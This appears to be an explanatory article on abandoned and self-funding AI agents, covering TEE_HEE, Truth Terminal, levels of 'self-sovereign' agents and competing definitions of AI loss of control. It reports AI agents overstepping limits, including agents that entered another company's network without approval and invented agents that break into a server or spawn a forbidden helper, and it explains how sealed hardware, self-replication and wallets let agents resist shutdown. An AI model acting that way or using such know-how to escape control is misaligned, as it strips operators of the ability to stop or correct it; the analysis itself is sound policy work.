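# Abandoned and self-funding AI agents: between tools and rogue AI

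## Agents that keep running after people stop watching them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with tools and reads the result. Somebody is usually waiting for that result, but people have also launched agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts or cloud budgets and then stopped watching them, sometimes on purpose. These agents are hard to classify as tools, since nobody may be directing them, or as rogue AI, since somebody launched them deliberately.

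The AI agent TEE_HEE is a useful example because its makers documented how they gave up control of it. They came from the AI company Nous Research and two crypto engineering groups, Teleport and Flashbots. According to the timeline in Phala's *Truth of AI Agent*, TEE_HEE went live on 29 October 2024 as an account on X (formerly Twitter). It posted every thirty minutes and had a wallet for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, Nous Research's launch post, explains that the makers wanted to prove that no person was secretly controlling the agent.

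### The parts, and who can switch them off

Like most agents, TEE_HEE is built around a language model, which only produces text. An ordinary program, called the loop, runs on a schedule, sends the model a prompt and acts on the reply. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the loop also draws on a memory, in this case a searchable database. All of this needs a machine to run on, and the agent needs its accounts and wallet to affect anything outside that machine.

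The operator is the person or organisation that launched an agent or now runs it. If anyone can change or stop the agent, the operator can. Operators normally control most of the ways to do this, but seldom all of them.

| Part | Who can normally switch it off | TEE_HEE in its first week |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that serves it, by refusing requests; the operator, if the model runs on the operator's own machine | OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models |
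| Loop | The operator, who can edit or stop the program | The makers could stop it but not edit it |
| Memory | The operator, who can edit or erase it | The makers could not alter it |
| Hosting | The cloud provider or the machine's owner | The makers, by cutting the power |
| Wallet | No bank can close it; whoever holds the key can empty it | Only the agent's program held the key |
| Accounts | The platform, by suspending them; the operator, with the password | X; the makers had no password |

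Cutting off the model or the machine halts the whole agent, while suspending the X account would leave the program running with nowhere to post. Once an operator abandons the agent, only the companies that provide these services can cut them off, and they have no particular reason to check on it.

How much a model's supplier can do depends on the kind of model. Some models run only on a company's computers, and agents use them over the internet. The company can close the customer's account or retire the model. The developer of an open-weight model has instead published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. No single company can withdraw such a model everywhere, because the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation, and if one host refuses to serve the model, another can. An agent that uses an open-weight model still needs a computer that somebody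 owns.

### Wallets, keys and sealed hardware

Crypto lets a program hold money without a bank's permission. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the features relevant to AI: anyone can create an account and move funds without registration or identification, payments are irreversible, and code can set the rules for settling them.

A crypto wallet stores the secret key that authorises spending, while the money itself is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the secret key to a password and the public key, which lets other people send money in, to an email address. Unlike a password, a secret key cannot be reset, so an owner who loses both the key and the backup phrase that can restore it loses the money permanently.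 An owner can instead leave the key with a custodian such as a crypto exchange, but the custodian then controls access, and if it shuts down or goes bankrupt, the owner may lose the money.

A program also has trouble keeping secrets, because the owner of the machine that stores its files can ordinarily read them. People who thought about self-supporting software saw early that a hosting provider might take the software's earnings. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* page proposes special hardware as a remedy. A new program creates its key inside a protected part of the processor, then proves to whoever is about to fund it that the key was created there.

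Such hardware is now called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter unless the hardware has a flaw. It also issues a signed certificate, called an attestation, with a digital fingerprint of the software inside. Outsiders can compare that fingerprint with published source code.

TEE_HEE's makers used a trusted execution environment (TEE) to lock themselves out. They gave the program inside it the login details of an email account and an X account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then replaced its password with a new one that nobody could see. It did the same on X, then linked the X account to that email address and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that might let a person back in. It produced the attestation, which included the name of the X account,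 only after completing these steps. The wallet needed less work, since the program could generate a new key inside the TEE and never release it.

The makers acknowledged several limits. After seven days the program printed the account credentials to a log, so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to a new AI owner. The program ran on a single machine, which could be unplugged. The model ran outside the sealed hardware, so the makers had to trust OpenRouter to execute the requests faithfully. A year later, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech found a problem the makers had not listed. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, they could extract keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, including the Intel type that TEE_HEE used, by placing a device between the processor and memory. Intel published its own notice of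 the research, *TEE.fail* (2025). The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most strangers but not the machine's owner, who is one of the people a TEE is meant to exclude.

### Where the money comes from, and how an agent spends it

Thirty-four minutes after the makers announced TEE_HEE, someone created a memecoin named $TEE. Neither the agent nor its makers were involved, as Phala stressed. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token with no underlying business, and its price depends on attention. In a February 2025 statement quoted in the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Meme Coins* (2025), SEC staff said that a memecoin's promoter tries to attract "an enthusiastic online community" and that people typically buy for entertainment, social interaction and culture.

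Memecoins can fund an agent because their value depends on attention, which an account that posts day and night is well placed to hold, and because anyone can send tokens to a public address unasked. An agent can therefore receive money without selling anything and without its operator deciding that it should, as happened with Truth Terminal, an earlier AI account on X.

Spending is a separate problem because online checkouts are designed for people. Several companies have designed payment systems for software, and x402 is the one whose traffic outsiders can measure. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, describes how it works. A program requests something, such as data, from a server. The server replies with a price and the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation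 to pay. An intermediary, called the facilitator, checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain. The exchange Coinbase contributed the protocol to a new foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services.

Hodge found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, averaging about 26 cents each. Nearly all of the money was in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. He then excluded addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total roughly in half, to $25.6 million. He attributes between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder to AI agents.

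The range is wide because an agent and a scheduled script leave the same record on the blockchain, so Hodge had to tell them apart by their behaviour. Even his looser test requires a payer's amounts to vary, because he assumes that a real agent buys from different services. He concedes that this may miss agents that pay one service repeatedly. An agent that only renews its own server would probably fit that pattern, so the figures are a weak guide to how many agents pay their own bills.

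### How supervision ends

An abandoned agent is one that keeps running after its operator has stopped supervising it, lost access to it, died or, in the case of an organization, dissolved. Which of these happened matters in practice.

Some operators deliberately give up control of their agents. TEE_HEE's makers gave up partial control for a week. Conway Research's *automaton*, an open-source design for agents that fund and copy themselves, requires no human operator. Its definition of an automaton ends with "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent without an operator still runs on a host's servers, and the host can shut it down. The project's creator reports buying more servers for automatons to run on.

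People probably most often stop watching an agent because they lose interest in it. The operator still has every password and could stop the agent in a minute. Otherwise, it runs until a payment card expires, a prepaid balance runs out, or a company retires the model it runs on. Anyone who traces the operator can still get the agent switched off by sending an email.

An operator who has lost an agent's credentials may be unable to intervene even if they want to. A cloud provider or social media platform can usually verify a customer and restore a login, but nobody can reissue a wallet's secret key. If the agent's program has its own copy of the key, it can keep spending money that the operator can no longer move.

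When an operator dies, the passwords may be lost, and the heirs may not know that the agent exists. The hosting company sees an account whose bills are still being paid. A similar problem arises when a company or informal group dissolves, but knowledge of how the agent worked is also split among several people, none of whom is still responsible for it. If the hosting company or the custodian that holds the agent's money fails, however, the agent is likely to stop.

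A self-funding agent pays its running costs from money it holds, whether earned, donated or left to it. It may still have an operator who reads its logs every day, while an abandoned agent may have no money and run for months on a forgotten company card. TEE_HEE was not clearly abandoned or self-funding, since its makers could still turn it off and describe no way for its ether to pay for the machine or the model. The two conditions matter most in combination. An abandoned agent that relies on someone's card stops when the card stops working, and an operator can shut down a self-funding agent. An agent that is both abandoned and self-funding has neither limit, though its host and its model supplier can still cut it off.

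### The idea before language models

People imagined that combination long before anyone could build it. In January 1998, eleven years before Bitcoin, the cryptographer Adam Back proposed a market in computing power on a mailing list of privacy activists. His message, *autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), described programs that would pay for their own processing and storage, and either send the profits to their creators or use them to "self propagate". He also saw that a well-funded program could pay its own costs while breaking into other people's machines. Bitcoin supplied the missing currency, and in 2011 a forum user called julz raised the idea again. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell developed it further in the same discussion.

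Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, imagined a file-hosting service with nobody in charge (a later storage company borrowed the name). Customers pay in bitcoin to keep a file online, and the program deletes the file if the balance stays negative for too long. The program uses its revenue to rent space with another hosting company and start a copy of itself there. It would not be intelligent enough to find new hosting companies, so it would have to buy that knowledge from people. A bidder supplies a script for setting up on a new host and puts up more than the full cost of the copy, which makes cheating unprofitable. The original program tests the copy, sends it customers, takes a share of its profits and can terminate it if it misbehaves. Once the copy has proved successful, the original repays the bidder with interest and gives the copy control of itself.

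Three years later, in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) tried to clarify the vocabulary by sorting these entities according to who or what makes the decisions. In a decentralised organisation, people decide under rules that code enforces. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) makes its own decisions but relies on people for work it cannot do, which Buterin called "automation at the center, humans at the edges". An autonomous agent needs no specific human involvement and may run without any living person knowing it exists. Buterin gave the computer virus as an existing example and a cloud service much like Maxwell's as a benign one. The simplest version of this service rents servers from a fixed list of providers. A more versatile one works out how to rent from any provider given only a link to its website, and still more versatile ones rewrite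 their own software or enter new industries.

In 2022 three researchers at the company Alternative Machine built a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, that earns money and copies itself. As described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024), the contract draws a picture from its own "genome" and sells it as a digital collectible. Once it has saved enough ether, it makes a copy of itself with mutations, so designs that sell well produce more copies. The population reached 225. Since an Ethereum contract cannot start a transaction, each one pays outsiders slightly more than their costs to trigger it. The researchers say they no longer control a contract once they deploy it. But they ran the trial on Rinkeby, a practice network whose ether had no market value, so it showed that the copying worked but not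 that anyone would pay real money for the pictures.

The old idea has come back under new names because language models can read a hosting company's sign-up page, which nothing in the StorJ sketch or the Rinkeby contracts could do. One of those names is "self-sovereign agents", which Qu, Zhao and colleagues analyse as an emerging prospect in *Self-Sovereign Agent*.

### Three questions to ask of any such agent

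Asking who can stop an agent, who pays for it, and who is responsible for it is more informative than calling it "autonomous", because that word applies to all these systems.

For an ordinary agent, the answer to all three questions is the operator. For TEE_HEE, the answers had already begun to differ in its first week. Its makers could stop it only by shutting down the machine, OpenRouter and X could each disable part of it, and the makers presumably paid the bills. The third question is the hardest to settle from the outside. Back noticed in 1998 that if the owners of rented computers need not inspect the code they run, whoever launches the code can spread the legal risk among them. Hodge finds the same difficulty in today's payment records. Public registries let people declare that an agent's address is theirs, but the declaration is voluntary, nobody verifies it, and most participants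 don't make one. No human approves the individual payments either, so an investigator who traces them finds only an address.

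## Definitions: where a tool ends and a rogue AI begins

A tool does what its operator wants and stops when the operator stops it. A rogue AI acts outside the authority its operator gave it and outside the operator's effective control. An agent that keeps working after its operator has died fits neither definition. It still does what the operator wanted, but the operator can no longer change its instructions or switch it off.

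Two bodies of theoretical work are relevant to such agents. One is about how independent an agent can become, and the other is about how people lose control of AI systems. Many of the same terms appear in both, often with different meanings.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. They break this down into four properties. Operational independence means it can run programs and use outside services without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move to other machines, copy itself or restart elsewhere, so that no single party can easily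 shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

Any agent that works overnight without supervision already has some operational independence. The other properties are rarer, and Qu and colleagues arrange them in four levels.

At level 1, the agent is a capable tool. It can browse the web and write code, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. Ending the process or revoking the agent's credentials stops it.

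A level 2 agent holds its own funds, and its expected income at least covers its running costs. An expired payment card no longer shuts it down. But it still depends on a particular host, or on an account that somebody opened with proof of identity, and the company that provides either one can disable the agent no matter how much money it has.

At level 3 the agent can set up copies of itself on new machines, so the lineage of copies can survive the loss of any one machine. Qu and colleagues describe this survival as a race, which the lineage wins if new copies start faster than hosts and platforms take old ones down. If the agent starts five copies a week, the population grows when hosts remove four a week and eventually dies out when they remove six. A level 3 agent cannot rework its own methods, so a change in a platform's rules or the loss of its only source of income could end the lineage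 without anyone tracking down the copies.

A level 4 agent can revise its strategies, tools and code, test the revisions and undo the bad ones. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach", because the agent keeps paying for itself and adapting with no single organisation directing or controlling it. Several organisations acting together might still stop it, and it would still have to pay for computing. Most of the countermeasures they suggest act on the agent's surroundings. For example, cloud companies could watch for unusual automated purchases of servers, and sensitive services could require proof that a customer is human. They also suggest making it possible to freeze or seize an agent's funds.

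The paper acknowledges that no level 4 agent exists. It describes existing examples, including Truth Terminal, as partial forms, and notes that most such systems have a single source of income, usually memecoins. The levels sort hypothetical systems by what it would take to stop them, which is useful even if nobody ever builds an agent at the last level.

The race at level 3 is a crude model, though, because it treats takedowns as separate events. A single new rule could shut down all the copies that share code, habits or a supplier. The race also weakens Qu and colleagues' reply to the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. They reply that central control affects how common such agents are but not whether they can exist. That may be true of the whole class, since someone can always try again, but by their own inequality, any particular lineage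 will die out if takedowns are fast enough.

Who controls the money also matters at the upper levels. If every copy draws on one wallet the developer set up, the developer can hinder them all by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet and passes surplus earnings to the developer as a tax, the developer collects an income but doesn't hold the copies' operating money. If the wallets are fully separate, the developer has neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, someone would probably still collect the profits from the first self-copying agents, but might not be able to stop them.

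### What a wallet adds

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it lets the agent earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim as a misconception and trace the confusion to two meanings of "autonomy". They define intelligence autonomy as acting on perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following fixed rules, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by the word. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what blockchain developers mean when they call a smart contract autonomous.

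A program can have either kind of autonomy without the other. Language-model agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can usually shut down their server. The self-copying picture contracts on the Rinkeby test network followed a fixed script, but their makers could no longer control them.

A wallet gives an agent what the survey calls automation, meaning the agent can pay for things without a person approving each payment. It doesn't make the model more capable, and the administrator can still shut down the server. Conventional financial companies can offer the same automation, and some already give programs access to their systems. According to the survey, blockchain payments do have the advantage of neutrality, because the network treats an agent's transactions like anyone else's and is hard to censor.

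This is a fair correction to the marketing, and it agrees with Qu and colleagues about level 2, where the host can still shut down a solvent agent. But automated payment matters more once the operator has gone, because it may then be the only reason the bills get paid, whereas before it only saved somebody the trouble of approving them. Elsewhere in the survey, Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency, and call for research into which of these threats are realistic.

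### Independence as a matter of degree

Execution autonomy can be a matter of degree. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) begin by asking who has the power to intervene decisively when a system must stop or change. They call this override power, and they call an agent sovereign to the extent that no single party has it. This deliberately narrow use of "sovereign" does not imply that the agent has a right to rule or to continue existing.

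On this account, an agent's sovereignty comes from where it runs. A cloud company can shut down a program that runs on its ordinary servers. But if the program runs inside a trusted execution environment, on a network of independently owned machines, with smart contracts assigning the work, no single company may be able to shut it down. Hu and Rong call this resistance to intervention "infrastructural hardness". It increases with the number and spread of the machines. It is also higher if only the agent controls its keys, if changing the system's rules takes agreement among many parties, if nobody can alter the code after launch, and if the agent's money does not depend on one provider.

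How hard an agent is to stop does not depend on its intelligence. A simple set of rules running on a major blockchain can be much harder to stop than the most capable model on a rented server.

Hu and Rong place three real projects on this scale. They put Spore.fun, a platform on which AI agents launch further agents, near the top because they say even its developers cannot access the agents' keys or terminate the agents. They put Truth Terminal lower because X could suspend its account. Freysa, an agent that guarded a prize fund while people tried to persuade it to pay out, was sovereign only over the prize money.

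Hu and Rong place Spore.fun high, while Qu and colleagues regard it as economically limited because it relies on memecoins. Hu and Rong are mainly interested in whether anyone could switch the agents off, and Qu and colleagues in whether the agents could keep going if nobody tried. The two assessments can both be right, because an agent could be nearly impossible to switch off and still run out of money.

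The scale has no units, and Hu and Rong give no rule for combining a very hard layer with a very soft one. They write that an agent inherits protection from each layer and is vulnerable to failure at any of them. To judge how hard an agent is to stop, one should rate it by the softest part it needs to run. Unplugging TEE_HEE's one machine, for example, would have stopped the agent, even though its sealed wallet key would have stayed safe.

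Hu and Rong suggest that parties acting together could stop an agent that no single party can stop. They also suggest that an agent's dependence on token markets and paid computing gives other people some leverage over it.

### Why unstoppable and rogue are different properties

This work on independence doesn't settle whether an agent is misbehaving. In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball describes "self-sovereign" and "rogue" as related but not synonymous. His example of the difference is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing got into another company's network without human knowledge or approval. He calls these agents rogue, but the model's parameters never left OpenAI's computers. The agents did not try to copy the parameters or obtain computing elsewhere, so someone could have cut the electricity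 as a last resort.

The opposite combination is an agent that nobody can switch off but that does only what its operator launched it to do. Ball thinks some self-sovereign agents may do useful, lawful work. He opposes banning them all because he thinks a ban would shut those agents out of the legitimate economy and push them towards crime.

Ball also considers the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable, but the evidence in his essay doesn't support that much confidence. Part of that evidence is his report of meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of these agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe. If they go ahead, every one of those agents will have had an authorised launch, but outsiders won't be able to infer from that whether the agents are safe.

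Ball takes his description of self-sovereign agents from Qu and colleagues but changes the meaning of "operational independence". He defines it as the ability of an agent "to decide what it wants to do", while in the original it means only working without real-time supervision. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue objectives set by a developer and never rewrite them, a limit they say keeps the risk analysis manageable. Ball's description could therefore include agents that change their original goal, which Qu and colleagues exclude.

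An agent with a fixed goal can still behave badly. Suppose a developer tells an agent to earn money. Qu and colleagues warn that such an agent may find illicit work more profitable than legitimate work and drift towards it, even if the developer never intended this. Fraud fits the literal instruction, though the developer presumably took honesty for granted. The broader the original instruction, the less it helps to ask whether the agent is still following it.

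### Testing an abandoned agent against the definitions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the literature on loss of control and found the existing definitions too diverse to yield a common one. Some definitions refer to control and others to oversight. This difference alone can decide whether an abandoned agent counts as a loss of control, because oversight ends when people stop reading the agent's logs, even if somebody could still intervene and so still has control.

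The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) counts control as lost only when AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A forgotten agent on a rented server does not qualify, because the hosting company can turn it off at little cost, but an agent that has copied itself across many hosts might.

The same report names three conditions for such a scenario: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. An abandoned agent that posts weather reports lacks the propensity, however long it keeps running. The report also mentions passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight weakens. An agent that everyone has forgotten does not fit that description either.

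Loss of control can begin with a deliberate launch. The report acknowledges that someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe less human control would be better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems as a possible cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International Report's definition but interprets it as covering only catastrophic or existential risks, which would exclude almost every abandoned agent that exists today.

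METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, uses a different concept, the rogue deployment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines this as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". METR had in mind agents inside AI companies that might start such a deployment themselves, and the wording is ambiguous outside that setting. If an agent's operator has died and the heirs have never heard of it, no living person knows that it is running, but somebody did permit it. Whether it counts as a rogue deployment depends on whether both knowledge and permission must be missing, and on whether a dead person's permission still counts. METR did not need to settle this, because the companies it studied still exist and can answer for their agents.

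METR also assesses separately whether agents could start a rogue deployment and whether they could make it robust against security and monitoring. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. This is much the same distinction as Ball's, since an agent can run without permission and still be easy to stop.

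Other definitions depend on what the agent does. Under *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent has lost control if three things are true at some moment:

- it takes an action outside the set that its operator has authorised in the current circumstances;
- the action has an observable effect on the outside world;
- no safeguard interrupts that effect.

The definition excludes thoughts about forbidden actions and attempts that a safeguard blocks. An investigator can therefore apply it by checking records of what happened, without guessing at the agent's reasoning. An abandoned agent that keeps to its instructions never meets the definition, even if it runs for twenty years and nobody can stop it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* similarly scores incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope and by what it did to avoid detection. An abandoned agent that stays on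 task would score nothing on either measure.

*Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, defines loss of control by both conduct and control: models diverge from authorised constraints to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. This is close to the meaning of "rogue AI" given at the start, which is an AI outside both authority and control. An abandoned agent may already have no operator able to constrain it, in which case the only missing element is divergence from its authorised constraints. Nobody would be responsible for noticing if that divergence began.

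Definitions based on steering cover more cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. TEE_HEE arguably met that definition in its first week, because its makers had deliberately left themselves little control beyond the power switch. The definition can still be useful, but it does not distinguish an emergency from an experiment. The paper accepts that control can be lost without the AI seeking power, but leaves such cases out of its review of the evidence.

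*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models on humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording refers to the model rather than the agent that runs on it. If an abandoned agent rents its model from a company, the company can still modify or withdraw the model, so humans have not lost control of the model, even if nobody controls the agent. If the agent runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whether humans have lost control in this sense depends on whether that copy counts as "a model".

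*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as people's ability to set goals and achieve them. By that definition, it matters whether anyone still wants something from the agent. An operator who has lost interest in it has no goal it could block, but an heir who wants to shut it down and can't has lost some control, even if the agent is simple. This is consistent with the paper's view that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence.

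### Four invented agents

Three questions distinguish most of these cases: did anyone authorise the agent's launch, can anyone stop it now, and is it still acting within its original purpose? Four invented agents follow as test cases.

A sailing club launched the tide agent to post the times of high water, then forgot about it, and the club's card still pays the bill. The exam agent belongs to a software company. During a test it broke into another firm's server to look for the answers, and it still runs on the company's own machines. The helper is a second agent that a bookkeeping agent set up, against instructions, to process the same invoices faster. The translator sells translations of old novels. Its operator has died, and it covers its own costs. It has copied itself across several hosts, as its operator intended.

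| Agent | Did anyone authorise the launch? | Can anyone stop it now? | Is it within its original purpose? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide agent | Yes | Yes, the club or its host | Yes | Abandoned tool |
| Exam agent | Yes | Yes, the company | No | Rogue while the company is unaware, but not self-sovereign |
| Helper | No | Yes, the bookkeeping agent's operator | Yes | Unauthorised; disputed whether rogue |
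| Translator | Yes | No single party | Yes | Self-sovereign; disputed whether rogue |

Few people would call the tide agent rogue, although it has escaped oversight and might count as running without human knowledge if everyone at the club has forgotten it.

The exam agent is a clear case of rogue AI under *The Missing Boundary*, because it took an unauthorised action with real effects. It falls well short of the International Report's definition, since the company can regain control by shutting down its own machines. IST's definition is harder to apply, because the company had the means to stop the break-in but did not know it was happening. The company could not exercise effective control without that knowledge, so it seems reasonable to call the agent rogue until the company finds out, and a misbehaving program on the company's own computers after that.

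The helper does work the operator wanted, but the operator had not permitted a second agent, so the dispute is over how much the good purpose excuses. METR's definition appears to cover the helper, and so does the one in *The Missing Boundary* if setting up the helper had an external effect. The International Report's definition does not, because the operator can switch the helper off. The stricter definitions seem better here, because an operator who asks for a result has not agreed to every means of getting it.

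### The agent that stays on purpose after its operator has gone

The translator is the most difficult case because it behaves exactly as it did before its operator died. If "rogue" describes conduct, the word cannot apply to it, and it would be odd if a death the agent may have no record of turned it from a tool into a threat.

The opposing argument is that authority is more than a list of permitted actions. An operator who tells an agent to translate old novels expects to be able to change the instruction later. If a court rules that one of the novels is still in copyright, a living operator would presumably tell the agent to stop selling it. An agent whose operator has died keeps selling it, as instructed but against the law. *The Missing Boundary* makes the set of authorised actions depend on current circumstances, which works well while somebody can say what new circumstances require.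 Once the operator has died, nobody can give an authoritative answer for situations the operator did not foresee.

One solution is to make an agent's authority expire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which every registered agent answers to a legal person. An agent that becomes detached from that person loses its authority when its credential expires or when it has gone too long without checking in, and participating services then refuse to deal with it. An agent set up to act on its own behalf could not register. Under this scheme, the translator would lose its authority on a definite date, even if its behaviour had not changed. This would remove the ambiguity only at services that join the system, and the translator could keep operating wherever a host or customer did not check.

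Another solution is to use separate words. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls an AI that acts beyond its owner's control "escaped" and one whose guardian has disappeared an "orphan". In these terms, the translator is an orphan, and the exam agent had escaped, at least until the company noticed. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction, uses "feralized" for agents that outlive their owners.

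It seems better to keep the terms separate, so that "rogue" still describes something an agent has done. The translator is then abandoned and self-sovereign, but it becomes rogue only if it goes beyond what its operator authorised. The copyright ruling shows how hard it may be to tell when that happens. The operator is gone, so nobody can ask whether they would have considered the continued sales a breach of the agent's purpose or would not have cared.

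## Case reports: agents given wallets and social media accounts

Real agents are harder to classify than invented ones because most of what outsiders know about them comes from people who built them, funded them or profited from their fame. To classify a real agent, it helps to know who held the keys to its wallet, who could post from its account, who could stop the program and what happened to it. The people involved with Truth Terminal, the best-known case, have given different answers to these questions.

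### How Truth Terminal came about

Andy Ayrey, a web designer and AI researcher in New Zealand, set up two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly. He published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. According to Dodge's *Slop World*, there were about 9,000 of them, and in one the models invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene image that people shared as a prank in the early days of the web.

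Ayrey then tried to train a copy of himself to talk to Claude in his place. He fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on his own chats with Claude. A coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests, so the model became a crude, attention-seeking caricature of him that kept returning to the goatse religion. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, puts the training data at only 500 megabytes.

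Ayrey gave the model an X account in 2024, in July according to Dodge, or in the spring according to Helm, a reporter for The Information. X could have suspended the account and Ayrey could have stopped the program, but Meta could not have recalled his copy of Llama.

### Who decided what it posted

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal the AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire*, call Truth Terminal an autonomous chatbot that generates its posts independently. But Nous Research said the operator copied the model's replies and posted them by hand, and objected that outsiders could not check whether he relayed them faithfully.

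Ayrey's own description is somewhere in between. He told Agnew that he selects "branches": the model writes several possible continuations, he picks out the promising parts, and the model continues from there. *Slop World* quotes him mentioning "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". But according to ChainCatcher, he also posted on X that the model had written all the tweets itself.

All of this can be true, because a person can shape a text considerably without writing any of it. If the model generates eight continuations at each of five points, there are 8⁵, or 32,768, possible posts. The model would have written every word of the post that appeared, but a person would have chosen it from among the others. Nobody has published how many branches Ayrey usually looked at or how many drafts he rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether he edited lightly or was closer to a co-author.

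An agent, as used so far, is a program in which the model chooses the actions. Truth Terminal only partly fit that definition when Ayrey chose which posts went out. Ayrey himself told Agnew that Truth Terminal did not fit clearly into the discussion of agents, and that he was unclear whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it or the bot.

Truth Terminal also influenced Ayrey, who said its humour had persuaded him to do things on its behalf. The model could read replies on X, and Marc Andreessen, its first large donor, believed that everyone who wrote to it, including him, was affecting how it developed. Some of these people had money at stake. Truth Terminal once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw the model into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto accounts.

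### The $50,000 grant

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was among Truth Terminal's first few dozen followers. At the time, the model was writing as if it owned a bitcoin wallet, though it had none. Ayrey responded by building one, according to ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), an English translation of an edited Chinese version of Andreessen's podcast.

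Truth Terminal then posted requests for money on X. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* lists requests for a computer processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it became less able to earn. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin, and Ayrey confirmed that it had arrived.

In a statement reproduced in ChainCatcher's *a16z founder comments on the birth of GOAT*, Andreessen called the payment an unconditional personal research grant to the bot "and its creators". On the podcast, he conceded that it amounted to sending the money to Ayrey. In a widely shared version of the story, he paid an AI "to help it escape into the wild", as a post quoted by the Daily Dot put it.

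The one purchase Andreessen described fits that reading. The model could not make images, and after a negotiation Ayrey received $1,000 of the grant and connected it to an image generator. The model's text affected how the money was spent, since Ayrey might never have built the connection otherwise, but he was both the seller and the person who had set up the buyer's wallet.

### Who created GOAT, and when it peaked

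Truth Terminal had posted about issuing its own token. International Business Times reported one plan to sell it only to people who had interacted with the agent enough. According to Andreessen, the agent had no way to create a token. It kept posting about a "new species of goatse" and promised to continue until "Goatseus Maximus" came into existence.

In October 2024 somebody launched a memecoin with that name, GOAT for short. Horowitz and Andreessen attribute it to an anonymous developer, and Andreessen said on the podcast that he did not know who it was. Agnew credits crypto traders, and Dodge "a crypto bro". None of them names the person or says that the bot or Ayrey launched the coin. The bot provided the name before the launch and publicity afterwards, but on the best available evidence, stories that an AI launched its own currency are wrong.

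GOAT's value rose quickly, from $150 million in the post in the Daily Dot to $300 million on a16z's page by 22 October. Dodge's article of 19 March 2025 gives the highest figure, $1.3 billion, but no date for it, so GOAT must have reached that value between late October 2024 and the article's publication. The January 2025 high of $2.4 billion in the same article is for Fartcoin, a different token inspired by Truth Terminal's posts.

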